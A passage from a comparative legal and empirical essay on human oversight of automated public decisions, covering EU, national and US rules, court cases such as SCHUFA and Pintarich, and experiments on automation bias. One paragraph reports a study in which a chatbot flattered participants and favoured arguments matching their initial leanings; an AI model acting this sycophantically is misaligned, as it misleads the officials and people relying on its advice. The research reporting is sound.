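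This memorandum keeps human oversight and human appeals, so Ferrari Zumbini's claim that the Trump administration radically scaled back its predecessor's emphasis on human oversight seems too strong here. But the memorandum did drop a useful right from the 2024 version, which told agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human alternative where practicable.

The American rule regulates the system, as the AI Act does, and instructs the government's own offices, as the Canadian directive does. It covers AI that is only one of the principal bases for a decision, so an agency cannot avoid it simply by adding an official. However, the waivers and words such as "appropriate" leave agencies a great deal of discretion.

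### One refusal under eight rules

The table shows what each rule would mean for the man with the back condition. An authority in Germany or Italy has to satisfy both its national rule and Article 22, and later the AI Act too.

| Rule | What it covers | May the score refuse him alone? | What if an official decides with the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with a legal or similar effect | Only if a law allows it, protects him and justifies using his health data | The ban does not apply |
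| Germany, section 35a (general rule) | Fully automated administrative decisions | Only if a legal provision allows it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | The section does not apply |
| Germany, section 31a (social benefits) | Fully automated decisions on social benefits | Not if his case gives a reason to involve an official, as a disputed diagnosis should | The section does not apply |
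| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 14 | AI used by public authorities | No | Allowed, and the official is responsible |
| Canada, federal directive | Systems that make or support federal decisions | No at level III, the likely result, but yes if the department gets it down to level II | The other duties for that level still apply |
| UK, 2025 Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Probably only if a law authorises it for a substantial public interest, with human review on request | The special safeguards do not apply, but other public-law duties do |
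| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | High-risk systems | The Act does not forbid it, but Article 22 may | The same oversight duties apply |
| US, M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for significant federal decisions | Yes, with testing, oversight and usually a human appeal | The same duties apply if the score is still a principal basis |

Italy gives the person affected the strongest right to have an official involved, and Canada probably gives him one too, as long as the department rates its system honestly. Elsewhere, the score alone may decide his case if the legislature has authorised this, although in Germany an official should at least look at the case if the medical evidence is disputed.

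The last column shows a weakness in the stricter laws. Article 22 and the German rules stop applying when an official takes the decision, and Italy's requirement is then met. An authority with a doubtful model can therefore satisfy all of them by adding an official, and French law creates the same temptation. The Canadian, American and AI Act duties are harder to avoid, because they still apply when the model only supports an official's decision. They would require an authority to test the score, or at least monitor how it performs, which may help the man more than a hurried official could.

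A legislature could combine the two approaches. It could reserve for officials the decisions that require judgement or could do lasting harm, and require testing and monitoring of every system that influences a decision, whoever signs it. This would cost more than any of the existing designs, and the outcome for the man would still depend on how the official uses his score.

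## When has a person really taken the decision?

Suppose the man with the back condition lives in France, and an official decides on his disability benefit with the model's help. She opens his file, sees the model's recommendation to refuse and clicks "confirm". Article 47 forbids fully automated decisions that use health data, so it matters whether her click counts as a human decision.

Hardly anyone thinks that clicking to approve an algorithm's output is enough to make the decision the official's own. In their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities say that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. People agree less about what the official must add, and about how an outsider could tell whether she added it.

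### Time, skill and a second look

In its 2022 study, the Conseil d'État regards human intervention as purely formal if the official lacks the time or the skills to reach her own view, or if her past decisions show that she considers nothing except the recommendation. By this test, an experienced doctor's review is purely formal if she has only three minutes per file. A trainee's review might be too, even with plenty of time, because he may lack the skills. The same is true of an official who has the time and the skills but whose past decisions show that she has stopped using them.

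The study gives two reasons for looking beyond the formal procedure. One is automation bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments. The other is anchoring bias, the difficulty of setting aside a first impression, which arises when the official sees the recommendation before reading the file.

The Defender of Rights suggests looking for something the official does in addition to what the system does. For example, she could carry out the same task herself and, if the results differ, choose between them. In its opinions, the CNIL has relied on steps of this kind, such as examining each case individually to rule out mistaken identity. It also accepted online exam-monitoring software that only alerted an invigilator, who had to check before confirming any suspicion of cheating. The Constitutional Council reasoned similarly about a tax-fraud program that collects material from the internet.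 It saw no fully automated decision, because officials had to corroborate and add to what the program found.

An extra step is easier to verify than an official's attention. It also takes time, and authorities often introduce these systems to spend less time on each file. An office that has halved its staff because of a new model will struggle to show that the remaining staff still assess every case.

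Winston Maxwell, whose work the Defender of Rights draws on, adds two conditions. The official must understand how the system works and its limits, and she must ask whether the case is unusual compared with the data the system learned from. If that data included hardly anyone with the man's condition, she should give his score less weight. These conditions seem right for a learning system but excessive for a program that compares an income with a ceiling.

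Maxwell also points out that formal authority can have little effect in practice. If the official has to justify every override to her manager but never an approval, approving is safer for her, even when she has doubts.

### The British draft

The UK's new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The most detailed list of criteria so far is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is still a draft. The person involved should:

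- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants organisations to apply these criteria to every decision about a person and to record how the human took part. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the decisions outside the sample. The human must also be involved before the decision takes effect. If an office sends out refusals at midnight and reviews them the next morning, the decisions are fully automated even if the review is thorough.

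Under the draft, designing the system also does not count as involvement in a decision, because it happens long before anyone applies. Typing in the data does not count either if the system then does the rest.

In one respect, the draft may protect people less than French law. The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A broad reading of this would exclude the benefit with the income ceiling, and an applicant whose income the program had misread would lose the special safeguards. But the ICO also lists determining tax liabilities as an example of a decision with legal effects, and tax programs mostly apply fixed rules too. The final guidance should clarify how far the exclusion extends.

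The old version stays available until the ICO finishes its consultation and finalises the new one, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It is not clear when that will be, but the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final text later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

### Who read the applications?

French admissions show how far practice can depart from such criteria. Applicants for undergraduate courses register their choices on Parcoursup, a national platform. Each institution then ranks its applications, often using its own algorithm or one supplied by the ministry. The platform matches these rankings with the applicants' choices.

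The Constitutional Council held that a university may not base its decision on an application exclusively on an algorithm. The admissions board, and then the relevant head, must assess the application's merits. The Defender of Rights doubts that boards can always do this in practice. In 2018, Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne received 14,777 applications for its law degree alone, and boards have about a month to review applications.

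At ten minutes each, those applications would take 2,463 hours to read. Someone working 140 hours that month could read 840, so the university would need about 18 people doing nothing else. With three or four people, each application would get about two minutes. A board might sensibly let the algorithm produce a first ranking and read only the borderline files, but then nobody has assessed the applicants at the bottom. A senator criticised Paris Descartes for this in 2019, saying the first ranking had screened out a significant share of its applicants.

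People still influence the result through the design of the ranking. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a political science institute, assesses applicants' grades partly against their class average, and its algorithm favours pupils on grants and those in a scheme to widen access to higher education. In 2023, pupils from that scheme made up 19 per cent of the applicants its algorithm selected, compared with the 3 per cent they would have made up under the ministry's tool. The professor who designed the algorithm openly calls this a sociological choice. A person made that choice deliberately and it has large effects, but it does not show that anyone considered a particular rejected applicant.

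The Defender of Rights found clearer evidence in the Affelnet case of 2021, in which the system rejected all of a girl's school choices, although her grades gave no reason to expect this. Her parents asked for the information behind the decision and found that her school assessments had counted as 0.000. The education authority corrected the mistake and explained that such a value could mean a pupil had been exempt or absent. The Defender of Rights replied that this was so rare that somebody should have checked.

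During the investigation, the authority produced no evidence that the committee meant to assist the regional director had been involved or given an opinion, and the Defender of Rights concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic. The zero was an accidental test of the staff, similar to the errors that an authority can plant deliberately.

The zero alone would have been weak evidence, because a tired committee can overlook one odd number. The lack of any trace of the committee's work made the conclusion convincing. The Defender of Rights also suggests that Affelnet may still be deciding on a massive scale without human involvement, at least for some pupils. That is plausible because the same procedure applied to other pupils, but the report describes only one complaint.

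### What does a 99 per cent approval rate show?

A court could count how often officials follow the system instead of investigating how they made each decision. The Conseil d'État treats a high approval rate as a clue, but not proof, that officials are not really taking the decisions themselves.

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of these errors that the official catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Then:

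- overrides, as a share of all outputs = e·d + (1 − e)·f
- wrong final decisions, as a share of all decisions = e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f

The table applies this to four imaginary offices, each with 10,000 decisions.

| Office | e | d | f | Approval rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive official | 2% | 50% | 0% | 99% | 200 | 100 |
| Poor system, inattentive official | 10% | 10% | 0% | 99% | 1,000 | 900 |
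| Poor system, random overrides | 10% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Good system, overconfident official | 2% | 50% | 5% | 94.1% | 200 | 590 |

In the first three offices, officials approve 99 per cent of outputs, but the number of wrong decisions ranges from 100 to 1,080. In the third, the official overturns one output in a hundred without looking at it. An authority that set its staff a quota of overrides to impress a court could get roughly the same behaviour.

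The official in the last office overrides the system almost six times as often as the others. She turns 200 errors into 590, although her override rate would make her look the most independent. An official improves on a system only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, that is, if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and she catches half of its errors, she can wrongly overturn only about 1 per cent of its correct outputs before she makes the results worse.

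The approval rate is much more informative once someone has independently measured the system's error rate. If an audit finds that a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and officials override it in 1 per cent, they cannot be catching more than a tenth of its errors. An authority would find it hard to present that as effective review. Without the audit, the same approval rate could mean that the model is almost always right.

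Officials may overturn some of a model's recommendations and still follow it blindly in the cases that matter most. Suppose the model recommends 9,500 grants and 500 refusals, and officials overturn 300 of the grants and none of the refusals. They have accepted 97 per cent of all recommendations, but 100 per cent of the refusals. A court should therefore ask for separate acceptance rates for recommended grants and recommended refusals.

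### When the score is already the decision

These tests all examine the official. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) instead asked how much the score determined what happened next.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked what data it held. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to contract with.

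The CJEU found that the conditions in Article 22 were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the referring German court, a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Where a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself the automated decision.

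The judges were worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 altogether, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally would not have the information. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores. It did not itself investigate what bank employees do with them.

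The judgment weakens the argument that a public authority can avoid Article 22 just by adding an official. If officials refuse the disability benefit in almost every case where the model's score is low, the score may itself be the decision, even though an official confirms each refusal. This may still be true if officials sometimes also refuse people with good scores.

The judgment should probably extend to authorities that score people themselves, but the CJEU has not said so. The court stressed that the case involved three parties, whereas a benefits authority may both calculate the score and use it. Such an authority has the information it needs to explain the score, which largely removes one of the court's concerns, but it could still avoid the safeguards by calling its score preparatory, which was the court's other concern.

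The family-benefits score resembles SCHUFA's more closely, since the national fund calculates it and controllers then decide whether to open a check. A claimant would have to show how regularly a high score leads to a check, and that the check significantly affects people. A request for one more payslip probably doesn't affect them significantly, but a home visit and a suspended payment might.

If a public score counts as a decision, the authority needs a law that permits it and protects the person affected. The CJEU took the minimum protections from the regulation's preamble. The person must be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and challenge the decision. The protections must also include sound statistical methods and precautions against errors and discrimination.

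The SCHUFA judgment is difficult to reconcile with the Conseil d'État's view. A conscientious doctor might read every file and agree with a very accurate model 99 times in 100. Under the French test, she takes the decisions, because she has the time, the skill and her own reasons. Under the SCHUFA test, a lawyer could still argue that the model's score plays a determining role. It is better to ask whether she would have reached the same result without the score. If she would have, it is hard to say that the score determined the result, but only someone who has seen her work could tell whether she would have.

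Liane Huttner, a legal scholar, proposes a test based on the system's output rather than the official's involvement. If the output is "directly applicable", meaning clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision without interpretation or discretion, the rules on full automation apply, regardless of who signs. "Refuse the benefit" would meet this test, while a note that two medical reports contradict each other would not. The Defender of Rights recommends the test as a fallback if nobody can agree on criteria for human involvement.

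This is much easier to apply than a test of attention, because a judge can look at the screen the official saw. However, it treats careful and careless officials alike, so an authority would gain nothing legally by giving its staff more time. In France, it would also trigger the ban on sensitive data for many benefits linked to disability, even where officials examine each case thoroughly. And an authority might evade the test by replacing "refuse" with a score of 23 out of 100 that everyone in the office understands as a refusal. That score would still be covered by SCHUFA, which is a good reason to use both tests.

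### Must anyone have made up their mind?

Under European law, human involvement determines which safeguards apply. In one Australian case, there was no decision at all because no person had reached a conclusion.

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official in Hobart discussed the matter with both men, then entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115 by 30 January 2015, a sum that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid the full sum on time.

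The official had not read the letter before it went out. He later testified that he had meant only to arrange payment of the tax itself and had not decided about the interest. In May 2016 the office waived a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already waived almost all of it in the letter and could not decide again.

Pintarich lost by two votes to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges thought the letter, naturally read, settled the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision needs both a mental process and an outward act that expresses its conclusion, a test also set out in AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). Nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a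 further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He thought a court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. If the official had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing error, the office could not have disowned it. The majority expected such situations to be rare. Kerr doubted this because human and automated decisions now depend so closely on each other.

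Kerr has the stronger argument, at least where someone has relied on the letter. The majority's test lets an authority benefit from its own inattention, because the authority is not bound by an outcome that its officials never considered. The test could also leave an applicant without a decision to challenge if she receives a refusal that nobody has considered. A statute can prevent this by treating a computer's output as the agency's decision, as does an Australian statute on business names that Kerr cited.

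The case was also unusual. The template did not match what the official intended, whereas a decision-making system may do exactly what the authority intended without any official considering the individual case. And the tax office chose not to argue that it had made an invalid decision that could be replaced.

French law avoids the problem by separating whose decision it is from whether a person really took it. The decision belongs to the authority and binds it even if no person was involved. Whether a person was really involved matters for the notice, the explanation and the use of sensitive data. This seems preferable because a citizen can rely on a letter without knowing what anyone was thinking when it was sent.

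### Proving that an approval was empty

To show that nobody assessed his case, the man with the back condition would need evidence about how many files the official approved that day, how long she had his open, whether she looked at the letter from his physiotherapist, whether the software allowed overrides, and whether her manager had discouraged them. The authority holds almost all of this evidence, and its software supplier may hold the rest.

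Under EU data protection law, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. If the authority claims that an official made the decision, it can refuse to provide that information, even though the person may need it to show that the claim is false.

Under French administrative law, a person affected by a decision can ask how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to it, even if an official took the decision. If the authority answers only that "the algorithm assisted the official", the person learns very little. They could then press for an account of what the official did after receiving the score, and for documents showing what the office had told the official to do. Anyone can also request administrative documents that prepare or assess an algorithm's results, and the authority's record of its data processing.

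These rights have gaps beyond the general protection of secrets. The Education Code exempts Parcoursup rankings from some of the duties to disclose algorithms, in order to keep the deliberations of admissions boards confidential. The Constitutional Council accepted this exemption, but it makes it hard for a rejected applicant to find out whether the board deliberated at all. Where a supplier owns the software, the authority may also need the supplier's consent to release the code.

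In court, the citizen should not bear the whole burden of proof. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU repeated that whoever is responsible for processing personal data must be able to show that the processing is lawful. Arguably, an authority that relies on human involvement to escape the ban must therefore be able to prove that involvement. French administrative judges can also order an authority to produce its records, and may accept a serious allegation as proven if the authority refuses without good reason.

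The citizen still has to make the allegation serious enough for a judge to act on. An impossible value, as in the Affelnet case, is good initial evidence, as is a refusal that arrives two minutes after the application or ignores a document that plainly contradicts it. A pattern is stronger evidence than a single lapse, but an individual has only one file. Associations can collect many files, and an institution such as the Defender of Rights can question the authority directly.

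The Defender of Rights wants the government to set binding criteria for human involvement. These could specify when the official intervenes, whether she checks the output or exercises discretion, and what she considers besides the output. Before introducing the system, each authority would define her task and the time and staff available, and it could then test whether her involvement was effective. The Conseil d'État made a similar proposal in 2014, but ten years later nobody had implemented it. Written criteria would let a court compare what happened with what the authority had promised.

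Good records matter just as much. In the *Pintarich* case, the Federal Court of Australia had the official's testimony and his note from three days before the letter went out, which recorded that the office was still considering the interest charge. The tax office had good reason to produce this evidence, because it won by proving that nobody had decided. An authority accused of rubber-stamping has reason to withhold such evidence, because it needs to show that a person did decide.

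The ICO's proposed record of human involvement would help, unless it were just a box marked "reviewed" that officials tick every time. Logs of when an official opened a file, which documents she viewed and when she confirmed the result would be harder to fake. They would also subject staff to close surveillance, so an authority should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them. The Conseil d'État suggested a milder measure, in which the software warns an official who departs from its output, lets her continue and logs the override. The log would show how often officials disagree with the system, but not whether they read the files when they agree.

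Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, authorities will have to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months if they control those logs. The logs record how the system operated, but they do not have to show whether the official opened the physiotherapist's letter.

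## What do experiments show about people who decide with algorithmic advice?

Experiments can help researchers judge whether officials really consider a file, which an office's logs cannot show. Researchers know the right decision in advance, choose what each participant sees and can plant errors in the advice. If participants who saw the advice get the cases with planted errors wrong more often than participants who did not, the advice caused the extra mistakes.

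When the task is to estimate a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moves people. In the "City Manager Game", an experiment from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants acting as city managers make a forecast, see advice from an AI system or a human expert, and submit a final forecast. Suppose a manager expects 1,000 benefit applications next month, the system predicts 1,400 and she settles on 1,100. She has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, so its weight is 0.25. Whether she should have moved further depends on how accurate the system is.

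### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow wrong advice despite better evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simple flight simulator. Some students monitored the instruments alone, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Many also followed wrong prompts from the aid, although their instruments contradicted it.

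Those students were novices, but experts make similar mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

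Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in a decision closer to public administration and did not find it. In the first study of their *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), 605 people in the Netherlands made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert.

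This result is compatible with the radiology result because the two experiments made different comparisons. The radiology experiment measured how much harm wrong advice does, while the Dutch study tested whether people trust a machine more than a person. Wrong advice could be equally misleading from either source. A wrongly refused benefit harms the claimant about as much whether a machine or a person misled the official.

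### Selective adherence

In their second study, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third study repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who also showed no automation bias. This time the researchers found no selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but nobody had run the same study with civil servants before the scandal, so civil servants may have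 differed from the public all along. If the explanation is right, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal.

People may also favour advice that matches their view of the individual case. Selten (2021) studied this with the Dutch police in *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*. In the version he published with two colleagues in 2023, officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Such officers might well reject a bad recommendation, but they might also reject a good one that contradicted a prejudice, which limits how far a fair system can correct unfair officers.

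In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether American defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if a court released them. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not judge how accurate they or the score were. The score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

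In a second experiment that year, Green and Chen added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the score. Some of these formats improved people's predictions, but none led participants to rely on the score more when it was more accurate. Because the participants were online workers rather than judges, these experiments show how people can misuse a score, but not how courts do.

### Professionals and a system that openly discriminates

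The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well, using gender and nationality in the "generic" models but not in the "fair" ones.

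In one experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers told this last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how many sums the applicant they hired had done, or how much the applicant they lent to had repaid.

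Participants rarely followed the models' advice, and did so equally often for both kinds of model. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

People mostly ignored the advice, but it still changed whom they chose, evidently by tipping close choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias over nationality.

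Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. Their analysis supports this only weakly, because people's stated preferences influenced their choices just as much without AI as with it. The experiment provides stronger evidence that professionals keep their prejudices when they receive advice than that they choose which advice to follow based on those prejudices.

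In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The JRC's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results support this for the situation tested, but choosing between two rows of characteristics on a screen is much simpler than hiring someone, and no real job was at stake.

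### Does a person improve on the system?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the system did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the system's advice.

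Hedges' g makes such different experiments comparable by dividing the difference between two averages by how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as most benefit decisions require.

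People and the system together did better than either alone when the people were better to begin with (0.46), but worse than the system alone when the system was better (−0.54).

In one of the experiments, a system recognised fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, because participants introduced more errors than they corrected. In the same experiment, the system was also 73 per cent accurate at identifying birds in pictures, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the combination reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the system, but they did not test this explanation directly.

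The comparison that matters to an authority depends on what the law allows. French law does not let a model decide alone on a benefit that depends on health data, so the authority must choose between an official with advice and an official without it. On average, people in the experiments decided better with advice. For the benefit with the income ceiling, the law also allows full automation, and an official who reviews every result of an accurate program could well make the results less accurate.

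The results behind these averages varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. The experiments also predate today's language models. As systems outperform people at more tasks, more decisions will probably resemble those in which human review lowered accuracy, unless authorities find better ways to divide the work. In three experiments, people and AI handled separate parts of a task, and the combined result was slightly positive, but the evidence was too limited to rule out chance.

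### Language models, and what happens with repeated use

Older systems usually gave a score or a category, while a language model also gives reasons for its answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was correct. Because all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, the trial cannot show whether the training helped, but it clearly did not fully protect them from bad advice.

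HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials but differed in race. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it in up to 90 per cent of cases.

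Such bias can persist after the advice stops. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people made 60 simulated hiring decisions, first alone, then with advice that favoured either men or women, and then alone again. When candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed the advice about 70 per cent of the time, and hardly anyone noticed that it was biased. Afterwards, those who had received the advice without explanations continued to favour the same sex as the system had. Those who had also seen explanations of what would have changed each recommendation tended to favour the other sex. Officials may therefore repeat a biased system's preferences, or overcorrect for them, even after an authority switches the system off.

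A chatbot that answers an official's questions can adapt its arguments to what she already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested this with 1,500 participants, who each completed ten of thirty tasks, ranging from stock-market forecasts to choices about redistribution and public policy. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's initial leaning than one that opposed it. It was also more flattering than critical in all thirty tasks. Even so, participants' choices became less polarised on average, so an agreeable chatbot does not necessarily push people further in the direction they already lean. But less polarised choices are not always better, and most of the tasks were unlike an official's decision about a stranger's application.

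There is much less evidence on months or years of use. An official who works with a system every day could learn where it goes wrong or gradually stop checking its output. Hour-long experiments cannot show which is more common. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends study designs that could.

### Explanations and feedback

Explaining the recommendation is the most popular remedy, but neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence significantly improved results across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

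Explaining an algorithm to people can make their decisions worse. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment he ran with Jan Biermann and John Horton, in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. An explanation of how the algorithm worked helped them recognise its bias, but their own estimates became less accurate. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also reports that people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation.

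Telling participants the correct answer after each round did improve their performance. A benefits office could give officials this feedback on income checks, because it can establish the true income later, but there may never be a correct answer to show the official in the case of the man with the back condition.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a possible reason why explanations so often fail. In the study, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, and explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was easier than solving the maze. A note that the woman's March payslip shows €1,240 meets this condition because an official can look at the payslip in seconds, but a list of twelve weighted factors does not, because the official would have to assess the whole case to know whether the weights made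 sense.

### Deciding first, or having to wait

Researchers can measure anchoring by showing one group the advice immediately and asking the other for a provisional decision first.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in animals' X-rays with advice from an AI. Those who recorded their own view before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. An official who decides first may therefore catch more of a system's errors but also overturn more of its correct results, which helps only if the system is poor enough or the official is good enough. To the researchers' surprise, the radiologists who recorded their view first took no longer over the task. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

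Giving people more time to decide is another way to weaken the anchor. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues gave participants between 10 and 25 seconds to predict how students would perform. Participants who had more time moved further from the AI's wrong predictions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several such measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who received the suggestion with an explanation. However, participants rated the most effective designs worst, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most.

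In the earlier example of an office with 600 applications a day, a thirty-second wait on each would take five hours in total, a sixth of the time its five officials have for files. The office could save time by imposing the wait only on recommended refusals, but officials would then be less likely to notice someone wrongly granted a benefit.

### Accountability and warnings

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated their flight experiment in 2000, this time making some students answer for their performance. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) considers this result important for experts in the public eye, such as judges.

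This kind of accountability covers approvals as well as overrides, so it does not make agreeing with the system the safe choice. But the JRC's interviews suggest that professionals who put their employer's interests first might respond to accountability by discriminating more carefully if they believe their employer prefers certain applicants.

Warnings have had mixed results. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect social groups with certain qualities. Participants in the JRC experiment discriminated despite an explicit warning about the generic model. But no group in that experiment used the model without a warning, so the warning may have prevented more discrimination.

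### Why do the results differ so much?

Participants followed biased advice in about 55 per cent of cases in the JRC's experiment, 70 per cent in Kuhl and Bush's and up to 90 per cent in the Washington experiment. Much of this difference probably comes from how hard it was to choose between the candidates. The JRC's applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so participants had their own reasons to prefer one. In the Washington experiment the qualified candidates were equally good, so the advice could break the tie. This is worrying for discretionary decisions, because a biased system has the most influence in close cases, where discretion matters most.

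The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The system's accuracy matters too. People who habitually follow advice will look reckless in an experiment where half of it is wrong, but the same habit is sensible with a system that is nearly always right.

The effect of expertise also varies. It protected some of the radiologists, and it may explain why people did so well with birds. But the police officers also used their professional intuition to decide which advice to accept. Expertise probably helps much more when people have learned from reliable feedback on their decisions than when it consists mainly of confidence.

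Participants in the maze experiments relied on wrong advice less when they could earn more by being right, and more when the maze was difficult. This suggests that people often follow a system because checking it is not worth the effort. Even a conscientious official with three minutes per file may do so for the same reason.

### What can a public authority infer?

A benefits office cannot apply an error rate from these experiments to its own staff, because the participants had no caseload, no manager and no applicant who might appeal. Real officials may take more care because someone's income depends on their decisions.

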